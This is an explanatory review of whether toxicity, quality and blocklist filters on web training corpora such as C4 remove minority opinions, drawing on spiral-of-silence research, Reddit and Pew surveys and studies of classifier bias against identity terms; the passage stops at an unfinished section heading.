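# Toxicity filtering of web text and the spiral of silence: do minority viewpoints drop out of training data and language models?

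## The question, and the steps between an opinion and a model's answer

Toxicity filtering removes abusive, hateful or obscene text from a language model's training data. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and today's chatbots and assistants are built on such models. Most of their training text comes from the web, and developers filter it so that the models will not repeat the worst of it. Researchers have shown that the filters remove text in some dialects of English, and some mentions of minority groups, more often than other text. It is much less clear whether they also remove minority views, meaning opinions held by fewer people than the rival opinion.

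Such opinions may already be scarce on the web. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in her theory of the spiral of silence that people who believe they are outnumbered speak up less, which makes their opinion look rarer than it is and discourages them further. If a filter removed these opinions more often than others, they would be even scarcer in the training data.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined web pages that a widely used filter had deleted for containing banned words, one of which was "sex". The deleted pages included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, as well as scientific and medical texts. The filter could remove pages arguing for or against same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues did not count how many deleted pages took each position, so their study doesn't show whether the filter affected one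 side more than the other.

### From a web crawl to a corpus

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text a model first trains on, before its developers turn it into an assistant. The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2019 it produced about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish.

The corpus in the same-sex marriage case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, made it by applying simple rules to the April 2019 crawl. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or question mark. They removed pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained placeholder text, or contained a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They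 deleted repeated passages and any page that a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. They also removed every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

Dodge and colleagues later published C4 both with and without the word-list rule, so anyone can measure how much the rule removed. It cut the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If so, a long argumentative essay is more likely to be deleted than a short product page, whatever view the essay defends.

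### How the filters work

Most work on the subject shares a definition of toxicity. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives it as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition mainly concerns manner, and an unpopular opinion can be expressed politely. But people often find a view unreasonable because they disagree with it, so "unreasonable" could cover some unpopular opinions too.

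A **blocklist** is the simplest toxicity filter: it removes any text that contains a banned word. The list used for C4 was originally made to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it is still in use. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a multilingual blocklist built from it for a small European model. Blocklists ignore context. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many instances of "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a dog or another animal. A milder variant, used for the ROOTS corpus, removes a text only when listed words make up a high proportion of it.

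A **toxicity classifier** is a model trained to score text for toxicity. Developers collect examples that people or another model have labelled toxic or harmless, and train the classifier to reproduce those labels. They then run it over the corpus and delete any text that scores above a threshold. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model whose developers trained separate classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, regardless of how toxic the web text in that language was overall. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) instead sets a separate filtering threshold for each source.

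The labels matter as much as the threshold. Most of the labels for the Apertus filter came from a dataset by Arnett and colleagues, which grades passages from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of bias (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability). On the bias scales, grade 1 covers text that only implies a biased belief, and grade 2 covers text that states one clearly without being overly aggressive. The Apertus developers had few toxic examples, so they counted any passage with a total above 0 as toxic. This makes a calmly worded prejudice toxic, so the filter partly targets opinions as well as the way they are expressed. The labeled passages also differ from web text. They come from public-domain collections, many of them of old books and newspapers, and *Common Corpus* (2025) warns that Celadon, another classifier trained on them, may not work on web text without adaptation.

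A **quality filter** keeps text that resembles a chosen reference and does not target toxicity. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and dropped pages that differed too much from them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt two such filters. The one modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences they tested but kept about nine-tenths of those that toxicity filters had flagged. The one modelled on recommended web pages removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of the flagged ones. If quality filters do remove minority views, it is probably because the pages expressing them are not written in the style of the reference.

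**Lists of banned sites** remove pages before any filter examines their text. *FineWeb2* (2025) used one to exclude adult sites. Others use UT1, a public catalogue of sites by category. In *FLUX* (2026), it removed 0.26% of a sample of crawled material. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, used UT1 to exclude adult sites, malware and "fake news". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded sites that spread Russian state propaganda, but still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. Excluding those sites is openly filtering by viewpoint, for a stated reason and without a toxicity score.

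### What developers use, and what they disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets, most of them from public leaderboards. They grouped the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight types.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on collections that researchers already trust | BERT |
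| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links with at least three Reddit upvotes | OpenWebText |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a reference | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Score texts and remove the high scorers | Dolma |
| Rule-based | Remove texts by word list or similar rule | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Exclude listed sites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Ask people to choose sources or label examples | ROOTS |
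| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own policy | Gemini |

For ten more models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy. They describe a decline in openness. The makers of C4 and some of its successors published their methods, and C4 is available in filtered and unfiltered form. Most developers now release neither their filtering scripts nor the results, and many reports describe the filtering only in a general sentence or two. A developer that reports no filtering may still have done some, but outsiders cannot test it.

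Later evidence supports this. Wan and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored large developers out of 100 and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Part of that fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, held the criteria fixed, compared successive releases within model families, and found that disclosure about pretraining fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. They also examined 27 models whose weights are public but whose training data and code mostly are not. Of these, 14 met the standard for stating the purpose of their data processing, ten for describing the methods and six for explaining the techniques. All 14 fully open models in the audit met all three standards, though this is partly by definition,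 since they counted as open because their data and code were accessible.

Two recent reports say too little about their filters for an outsider to rebuild them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated removal of "not safe for work" content and personal data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has one sentence about a classifier for "sensitive content".

The newest open corpora are more useful, and not all of them filter for toxicity as older ones did. The Allen Institute for AI used classifiers for hate and sexual content on its earlier corpus, Dolma. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists no toxicity classifier in its account of how the institute prepared web text for the successor, Dolma 3. A banned-site list for spam and adult pages, together with rules on length, repetition and language, removed 84.6% of the initial 252.6 billion documents. After removing duplicates, the developers sorted the rest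 into 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content", and 20 grades of quality, then decided how much of each to use. This leaves little to test for someone studying only toxicity filters, but the topic weights and quality grades could also change which opinions appear in the training data.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) took a different approach with a Portuguese corpus, setting aside documents with a toxicity score above 3 and publishing them as a separate "excluded" set. This approach suits an auditor best, but it is unusual. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that models with public weights are often released without the filtering pipeline or the rejected sources.

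### Dialect, identity mention and opinion

Even researchers who have the deleted text can easily measure dialect or identity mentions when they mean to measure opinions. Dialect concerns how someone writes. An identity mention is a word or name that refers to a group or one of its members, whoever wrote it. An opinion is a position the text takes. A complaint about a late bus may be in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans use, and express a view that every passenger shares. A news report may mention a lesbian mayor without taking a position on anything. An essay in textbook English may argue for abolishing private cars. A filter could delete any one of these texts and keep the other two.

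Dodge and colleagues measured dialect and identity mentions separately, and declined to guess who had written each page, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. Yet they introduce the dialect test as a study of whether the filter removes "minority voices". Readers could take that phrase to mean minority opinions, which the test did not measure.

Holding a minority view is also different from belonging to a minority group. Members of a minority group disagree with one another, and on many questions most of them side with the national majority. Some rare views are hateful, such as the view that one ethnic group should lose the vote. Others are harmless, such as the wish to put the whole world on a single time zone. A view can also be rare in the country but common within a group. For example, nearly all members of a religious community that makes up 2% of the population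 might agree that shops should close on Saturdays. A toxicity filter is supposed to remove much of the hateful kind, so a fall in the share of minority views is not in itself a fault, and anyone testing for one has to specify which views count.

### The chain, and its arithmetic

An opinion passes through six stages on its way to a model's answer. Someone holds it and puts it in writing. A crawler collects the page, and the filters keep it. The model learns from the page, and finally the opinion appears in the assistant's answer. That last stage depends on post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and on any guardrail, a separate model that blocks prompts or answers.

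Up to the point where the corpus is complete, a short formula describes the losses. Take two rival opinions and count the texts for each. The number of texts in the corpus that favour the minority view equals the number of people who hold it, times the average number of texts each of them writes for it, times the share of those texts that the crawler collects, times the share of the collected texts that the filters keep. The same product gives the number for the majority view. Dividing one by the other gives:

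odds in corpus = odds in population × voicing ratio × crawling ratio × filtering ratio

The odds are the minority count divided by the majority count. Each ratio is a selection ratio, the rate at which the minority side passes a step divided by the rate for the majority side. The ratio is 1 when both sides pass at the same rate, even if that rate is low. For example, a filter that deletes 10% of the texts on each side has a ratio of 1. If it deletes 19% of the minority's texts and 10% of the majority's, the ratio is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9.

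In an example with invented numbers, one person in five holds the minority view, so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share.

| Stage | Invented ratio | Odds | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Voiced | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11.1% |
| Crawled | 0.8 | 0.10 | 9.1% |
| Kept | 0.9 | 0.09 | 8.3% |

In this example the view loses more than half its share, and the filter accounts for less than one percentage point of the loss. Switching the filter off would raise the share only to 9.1%, because no filter setting can recover opinions that people didn't post before the crawl. A developer could raise the share by deleting more of the majority's texts or repeating the minority's, but neither would supply the arguments that nobody wrote down. The crawl also doesn't show what is missing. For this reason, *Mapping the Spiral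 of Silence* (2025), a study of Reddit communities, rejected crawled posts as a starting point and surveyed the members instead.

With other numbers the filter could matter a great deal, especially for very rare views, even if it removes few documents overall. A filter that removes 5% of all documents can remove at most a quarter of the documents containing a view that appears in 20% of them, but it could remove every document containing a view that appears in 4%.

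Crawling affects whose writing reaches the training data. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States, and that India, with its tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location only roughly indicates where a writer lives, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Site owners can also refuse to have their pages crawled. When the Apertus developers applied owners' current refusals to older crawls, they lost about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. It is unknown whether such losses fall more heavily on one side of any dispute.

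The formula stops at the corpus because the last two stages are not simply proportional. If one in twelve training texts favours a view, the model will not necessarily express that view in one in twelve answers. It may give the more common answer nearly every time, or post-training may have trained it to present both sides.

The idea that the spiral of silence and toxicity filtering compound each other is still a hypothesis. The theory concerns people who fear isolation, while a filter applies a rule to text, and the two effects compound only if the filtering ratio for the view in question is below 1. No published study appears to have measured the whole chain from opinion to model's answer for even one opinion. The closest work linking the theory to language models is *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), in which groups of models stated opinions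 in turn. A majority came to dominate when the models had both assigned personas and a record of earlier opinions; with personas alone, opinions stayed diverse. The experiments tested what models pick up from one another in conversation and did not examine what filters had removed from their training data.

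## Check whether people with minority views write less online

Before blaming a filter for a missing opinion, an auditor needs to know whether the people who hold it wrote about it. The spiral of silence is the best-known reason to think they write less than their opponents. Researchers have tested the theory for about fifty years, mostly by asking people whether they would speak up, and have usually found a small effect in the direction Noelle-Neumann predicted. There is much less evidence from counting what people posted.

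### How the spiral works

The theory grew out of a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. From December until September the two main parties stayed level in the polls, while people's expectations about who would win moved steadily. In the last days before the vote, 3 to 4% of voters shifted towards the party most people expected to win. Noelle-Neumann published her explanation in a 1974 article and later in a book, *The Spiral of Silence*, whose second edition (1993) added a chapter answering her critics.

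In her account, people fear isolation, so they monitor the opinion climate, meaning what others think and how that is changing. She called this ability a quasi-statistical sense. People talk freely when they believe their side is gaining and keep quiet when they believe it is losing, which makes the losing side seem even smaller. Noelle-Neumann counted wearing a campaign button as talking, and leaving it off despite firm convictions as keeping quiet. A comment on a website fits easily into that definition.

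The mass media play a large part in the theory. People can't learn what a whole country thinks from their acquaintances, so they infer it partly from newspapers and television. The media can therefore change what people say without changing what they think. They also supply arguments, and someone who repeats a familiar argument is less likely to be isolated. According to McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*, a textbook page, Noelle-Neumann reported that she had never found a spiral of silence that went against the media's position on a topic.

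In her best-known test, survey interviewers asked people to imagine a five-hour train journey with a stranger who held a stated opinion on a disputed subject, and to say whether they would like to talk to that person. If the theory is right, people who think their side is losing should be less inclined to talk. She later wrote a version set on a bus, accepting that the train might not suit every country.

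Some people speak up whatever the climate of opinion. Noelle-Neumann called those who cling to a losing opinion the "hard core", and those who champion a new one early the "avant-garde". They matter a great deal when studying a corpus, because it contains texts rather than people. Suppose 30% of a view's holders write four posts each about it, while 50% of their opponents write two each. That makes 1.2 posts per holder and 1.0 per opponent, so the view is over-represented online even though most of its holders write nothing about it.

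Preference falsification, which means saying something one doesn't think, is easy to confuse with the spiral of silence. It distorts a corpus more than silence does. Suppose 20 of 100 people hold the minority view, and everyone who speaks writes one post. If ten of the 20 keep quiet, the view has ten posts out of 90, or 11.1%. If those ten write in favour of the majority view instead, the minority view has ten posts out of 100, or 10%, and nobody reading the corpus can tell which posts are insincere.

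Pluralistic ignorance means that many people misjudge what others think. It can start a spiral of silence even around a view that most people hold, because each of them may feel alone and not voice it. Most tests of the theory sort people by whether they *believe* they are in the minority, so the results apply to minority views only where those beliefs are roughly right.

### How large the effect is

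In 1997, Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan published the first meta-analysis, which pooled results from 17 earlier studies. According to *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019), the meta-analysis found that people who thought others agreed with them were slightly more willing to speak, and the effect was statistically significant.

Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.10 between the perceived opinion climate and expressing a political opinion (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The relationship was no weaker online than offline, and it did not depend on how researchers designed the study or measured the opinion climate. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours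 about issues they experience in their own lives ("obtrusive" issues).

That last result fits poorly with Noelle-Neumann's view that the anonymous public mattered most. It also suggests that the larger figure is the wrong one to apply to training data, because strangers can read most of what a crawler collects, while posts shared with friends and family are often behind a login.

In August and September 2013, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance. *Social Media and the "Spiral of Silence"* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86% were willing to discuss the subject in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to discuss it on those sites. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because the 86% includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of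 four settings. Willingness in each setting ranged from 66% at work to 75% at a family dinner. Of the 14% unwilling to talk in person, only 0.3% were willing to post about it.

To assess the spiral of silence, we can compare how willing people were to join a discussion when they felt that their audience agreed with them and when they did not. Hampton and colleagues report ratios of 1.91 for Facebook, 2.92 for coworkers, 1.90 for a family dinner and 1.42 for friends at a restaurant. They describe these figures as "times more likely", but they are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference in likelihood when many people are willing. If 45% of Facebook users who felt supported would join a discussion, an odds ratio of 1.91 implies that about 30% of the others would. That makes the others two-thirds as likely to join, whereas "1.91 times more likely" suggests about half.

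The survey also found that only 16% of Facebook users thought their network on Facebook disagreed with them about the leaks, while 63% thought it agreed and the rest didn't know. Yet Americans were almost evenly split in another Pew poll, with 49% saying the leaks served the public interest and 44% saying the leaks harmed it. Many people on both sides must therefore have thought that their network shared their view.

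### What Reddit users say they would post

The most detailed recent study of online communities is *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, by Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, who surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit. To find topics on which members disagreed but might not post, they had GPT-4, a language model, propose topics with two opposing viewpoints each, then asked members to check them. In one check, 63 members saw one proposed topic alongside four that had come up in the community, and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. They chose the proposed topic 18.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

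In the main survey, participants said which viewpoint they agreed with and whether most of the community agreed too. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed that viewpoint, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it under their main account. The final sample had 439 responses from 58 people, covering 11 topics and 12 communities.

When participants thought the majority was neutral or disagreed with them, they gave a rating above the midpoint 27.9% of the time. When they thought the majority agreed, they did so about half the time; the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%. The gap was widest for affirmative action, where people who felt supported were about four times as likely to say they would post. On the ethics of drone warfare, people who felt supported were less likely to say so.

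Zhao and colleagues say that 72.1% of those in the perceived minority "remain silent", which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. They did not observe whether anyone stayed silent, and the 72.1% includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale, neither likely nor unlikely to post.

The table shows the results of these studies as ratios to make them easier to compare. The ratios converted from correlations assume that half the respondents felt outnumbered and half were willing to speak. The Facebook row assumes the 45% used above, and the Reddit rows use the reported percentages.

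| Evidence | Willing, feels outnumbered | Willing, feels supported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthes and colleagues, all studies | 45% | 55% | 0.82 |
| Matthes and colleagues, close ties and obtrusive issues | 33% | 67% | 0.49 |
| Hampton and colleagues, Facebook | 30% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues, posting on Reddit | 27.9% | 47.2% or 52.8% | 0.59 or 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues, upvoting on Reddit | 65.4% | 83.0% | 0.79 |

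Each side of a dispute contains people who feel outnumbered and people who don't, so none of these is the voicing ratio for a particular opinion. If a third of one side and a fifth of the other felt outnumbered, the difference between the two sides would be much smaller than the table suggests.

The Reddit study is also small, and some of its results have changed between versions. An earlier version of *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, with 627 responses from 108 people, reported that members silenced themselves less in communities they saw as inclusive. That result is no longer statistically significant in the current version, although a similar result for communities they saw as diverse is significant. The main finding changed little, from 72.6% to 72.1%.

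Zhao and colleagues dropped 74 responses in which participants thought the community should not allow the viewpoint they agreed with. This suited their aim of studying acceptable opinions that go unposted, but it left out many of the opinions that a toxicity filter would be most likely to remove. The study therefore can't show how often people post those opinions.

People who post are unlikely to be typical of their side. Participants who agreed more strongly with a viewpoint were more willing to post it, and Hampton and colleagues also found that people with strong feelings were more willing to talk. If the people who still post an unpopular view are also its angriest supporters, their posts would look more toxic than a typical supporter's, and a filter would remove more of them. Silence among moderates would therefore make the filter's effect worse. Nobody seems to have tested this.

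### What critics object to

Fuchs and colleagues (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, surveyed people in Germany to test the theory's central hypothesis and concluded that willingness to speak in public was unrelated to whether people thought they were in the majority. One null result can't outweigh 66 pooled studies, but such results are to be expected when the average correlation is 0.10, and the theory predicts poorly on any single issue.

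A more basic objection is that people may not do what they tell an interviewer they would do. Thurre and colleagues suspect that hypothetical questions are one reason the measured effects are so small, since people have little fear of an imagined stranger on a train. They proposed using reported actions instead, such as signing petitions, displaying one's political views and joining demonstrations, and applied this to survey data from 195,194 people in 15 European countries. They also measured the opinion climate from respondents' own opinions rather than from people's guesses about what others think. These measures come closer to what an auditor needs, though people can still misremember what they did.

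Timing is another weakness, because a spiral is a process and a single survey may take place before it starts or after it ends. Thurre and colleagues cite a review that found that 28 of 32 studies ignored the timing of their test or got it wrong. In *Observing the "Spiral" in the Spiral of Silence*, Matthes addressed this by interviewing the same people three times about unemployment and comparing changes in the perceived climate with changes in how much they spoke. The results supported the dynamic version of the theory.

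Critics have also long complained that Noelle-Neumann neglected reference groups, meaning the family, friends and colleagues whose approval people care about most. She acknowledged these groups but thought them less influential than the media. Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022) argue in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* that social media make this neglect more serious, because people now constantly watch their acquaintances and know their acquaintances can watch them.

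A mathematical model shows how holding a minority view can discourage people from speaking. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (Castillo and Cozzo, 2025) builds on earlier work in which people gain one point when a contact voices agreement, lose one when a contact voices disagreement, and lose a small amount, *c*, whenever they speak. Let *T* be the share of a person's contacts who hold the same opinion. If both sides are speaking, the expected gain is *T* − (1 − *T*) − *c*, which is positive only when *T* is above (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.2, *T* must be above 60%. If the opponents are silent, the expected gain is *T* − *c*, so *T* only has to be above 20%.

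These conditions don't depend on the group's share of the country's population. A view held by 5% of the population can flourish if its holders mostly know one another, and one held by 40% can vanish if they are scattered. Once a group in the model has fallen silent, restoring the earlier conditions may not bring it back. The model's idealised people never change their minds or pretend to agree, but the results fit what happens on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues found that opponents of abortion felt outnumbered in r/politics and supported in r/conservative. A crawler that collects both communities would pick up their view from r/conservative.

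Reddit users reported holding back even though they go by pseudonyms, and Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment that found the same in a fully anonymous forum, so anonymity does not seem to end the fear of isolation altogether. It does seem to help somewhat. Votes on Reddit are anonymous, and participants said they would upvote 53.3% of the minority viewpoints that they were unwilling to post. A training corpus usually contains the comments but not the names or opinions of the people who voted for them, so this form of expression is mostly lost.

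But if people hold back even when nobody can identify them, fear of isolation may not be the whole explanation. They may want to avoid a pointless argument, or think an unpopular comment isn't worth other people's time. An auditor doesn't need to know the motive, since the same text is missing from the corpus either way, but it matters to anyone trying to recover the missing opinions.

### When abuse causes the silence

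Abuse, like being outnumbered, can keep people quiet, which complicates the case against toxicity filters. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, cite research showing that toxic language discourages people from joining online discussions and disproportionately silences minority or marginalised groups. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that many people stay out of hostile political conversations to avoid harassment. The people who write the abuse seem less easily deterred. In a Facebook study that Zhao and colleagues describe, users kept expressing racist views even though these were in the minority.

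Moderators who remove abuse from a live site may therefore increase the range of opinions on it. In two further studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, people were more willing to take part in a moderated political forum than in an unmoderated one, and more willing to post about their mental health in moderated spaces.

Their own data appear to show the opposite. In communities where moderators removed a larger share of submissions, participants were less willing to post views they thought unpopular, perhaps because they expected moderators to remove those as well. This is weak evidence that moderation silences people, because the study compares only 12 communities at one time, and the one with the highest removal rate, r/changemyview, was also one of only two where some participants preferred to post a view as part of the minority. When the researchers instead measured moderation by the number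 of subscribers per moderator, they found more self-silencing where each moderator had more subscribers, which suggests that self-silencing is associated with lighter moderation. Large communities may have both more removals and busier moderators.

Filtering a training corpus can't bring back people whom abuse drove off a site, because the developer deletes the abusive comments only from a copy. The originals stay up, and the people who left never learn of the deletion. When moderators delete a comment from the live site, however, the next visitor sees a different discussion and may decide to join it.

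Suppose a forum has ten posts for a minority view, two of them abusive, and 90 for the majority view, 30 of them abusive. Removing the abusive posts from either the live site or the copy leaves eight posts against 60, which raises the minority's share from 10% to 11.8%. On the live site, seven people who had been keeping quiet might then each add a post for the minority view, raising its share to 20%, but in the copy it would stay at 11.8%. A toxicity filter can therefore increase a minority view's share if its opponents are more often abusive, but only by removing their posts.

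### Posts that disappear before the crawl

Moderation also affects a corpus directly, since a crawler can't collect a post that a site has already deleted. In the formula for the odds in the corpus, these deletions lower the crawling ratio if they remove a larger share of the minority side's posts. Moderators of the 12 Reddit communities removed between 16.0% and 41.5% of submissions, with a median of 31.9%, whereas C4's blocklist removed about 8% of documents. Many of the Reddit removals were probably spam or off-topic posts, so the comparison shows only how much each step removes.

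Habibi and colleagues cite work showing that moderation can wrongly target people who describe their own encounters with racism, and that automated systems react to swear words and to harmless words that often appear near hate speech. The first error affects a particular group and subject. It would also affect which opinions remain online if the deleted posts supported one side of a dispute, such as whether racism is common, but the finding alone doesn't establish that.

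Habibi and colleagues tested how removing posts rated toxic changes a discussion as a whole, using 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts. They scored each tweet's toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that several platforms use for moderation. They also converted each tweet into a list of numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then removed the tweets above a toxicity threshold and measured how far the overall distribution of meanings moved. At the common threshold of 0.8, it moved about as far as it would if four of the sample's 67 topics were deleted. Removing tweets at random produced no such shift.

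Toxic wording accounted for only part of the distortion. The distortion shrank when a language model rewrote the toxic tweets politely and kept their main point, so deleting them must also have removed some content. However, the mix of meanings could change because whole subjects were lost, or because both sides of an argument were lost equally. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that removing tweets for toxicity affects opinions, but it doesn't show which ones.

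Twitter had already moderated these tweets, so the experiment measured the effect of a further round of removal. A corpus filter also acts on text that platforms have already moderated. If a platform and a developer use similar classifiers, the platform will already have deleted many of the posts that the filter would have caught. An auditor who tests only the filter could then find that it removes very little of a minority view, even though the platform's classifier removed much more of it before the crawl.

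### Estimate the voicing ratio

To estimate how much of a view goes unwritten, survey a community privately, count its posts, and compare the two:

voicing ratio = odds among posts ÷ odds among members

Zhao and colleagues published figures for r/politics, where members post links to news articles, that allow a rough calculation they did not make themselves. Of the 218 active members they surveyed, 58.6% were liberal, and 74.4% of the links the researchers could classify went to liberal-leaning outlets. There were therefore 0.71 non-liberal members for each liberal member (0.414/0.586), but 0.34 links to other outlets for each link to a liberal-leaning one (0.256/0.744). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives about 0.49, so non-liberal members on average posted roughly half as many links matching their views as liberal members did.

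The ratio is quite uncertain. Even if the 218 members were a random sample, the margin of error on their politics would allow a ratio from about 0.37 to 0.64. They were volunteers from a paid survey site. Only 59.1% of the 50,000 links had ratings, an outlet's leaning is a crude guide to the opinion of the person who links to it, and the non-liberal group combines moderates with conservatives. A few prolific posters could also account for much of the gap.

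A study designed to test this could avoid most of these problems. It would start with one disputed question and state both positions clearly, since "liberal" and "conservative" each cover dozens of opinions. Researchers should draw respondents from all members, including those who only read, and ask them what they think, what they believe the others think, and how often they have posted on the subject, including from temporary accounts. In the Reddit study, participants chose a temporary account as their preferred alternative for eleven unpopular viewpoints that they would not post under their main account. Anyone who counts only main accounts would miss such posts and treat their writers as silent.

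The posts should come from the same period as the survey, and researchers should collect them within minutes of publication, before moderators can act. Collecting them again a few weeks later would show how many of each side's posts had disappeared, so researchers could distinguish moderation from silence. People should label the position each post takes, because a post that quotes an opinion to attack it uses many of the same words as one that defends it. Counting authors as well as posts would show whether a small, committed group is posting enough to make up for the silence of most people who share its view.

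A ratio below 1 shows that people who hold the view write less, but not why. They may be older, busier or less interested in politics. If participants agree to link their survey answers to their accounts, researchers can compare people who hold the same opinion but differ in whether they feel outnumbered. If those who feel outnumbered write less, that would be much better evidence of a spiral of silence. Researchers also can't generalize from one community to the whole web, because people who keep quiet in one place may write freely in another. The survey and the count should therefore cover several communities, including some where the view is popular.

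## Find out why a filter marks harmless text as toxic

After someone posts an opinion and a crawler collects it, a filter can still remove it. If the filter removes a harmless text, an auditor needs to know why, because the cause shows which other texts are at risk. Unlike a blocklist, a toxicity classifier can use context, but it learns the wrong patterns if its training comments are unrepresentative or wrongly labelled.

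### Words without context

C4's blocklist removed sex education and medical pages, as well as pornography, if they contained the word "sex". Blocklists can also remove harmless text that contains reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. For example, a list that bans "queer" removes "We fought hard for queer rights" along with the insults.

That sentence comes from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences in which harmless examples closely resemble hateful ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used HateCheck to test a published list of offensive words, after removing very common words from it. The list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences. It also missed 60.7% of the "implicit" hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or open insults, and most of what it did catch contained identity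 words such as "gay" and "black". With the common words restored, the list missed 45.7% of the implicit hate but flagged 70.2% of the harmless sentences. HateCheck is deliberately difficult, so the same list would flag far less of an ordinary corpus.

### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults in the labelled data. **Sampling bias** arises because much abuse targets minority groups, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. **Annotation bias** arises when raters label harmless text toxic, for instance because they don't know the dialect.

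The classic study of sampling bias is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments.

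Those percentages allow a rough count. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, 10,000 comments would divide like this:

| | Contains "gay" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 29 | 931 | 960 |
| Not toxic | 21 | 9,019 | 9,040 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

About 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9% of the rest. A classifier that used only the word's presence would do best to label all 50 such comments toxic, and it would be wrong about 21 of them. Real classifiers also use the surrounding words, but the whole dataset has only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" for them to learn from. Not every group's name has this problem. By the same calculation, about 38% of comments containing "homosexual" are toxic, but only 11% of those containing "black" and 10% of those containing "feminist".

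Dixon and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance was the cause. They inserted identity words into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the affected words. The differences in false alarms between identity words shrank by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead made the differences slightly larger. The imbalance was therefore a cause, though most of the difference remained after the retraining.

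Identity terms trigger this error, so a filter with this fault, like C4's blocklist, could remove text from both sides of a debate about same-sex marriage. It would change the balance of opinion only if one side used these terms more often or in ways the classifier scored as more toxic.

### How a dialect came to look abusive

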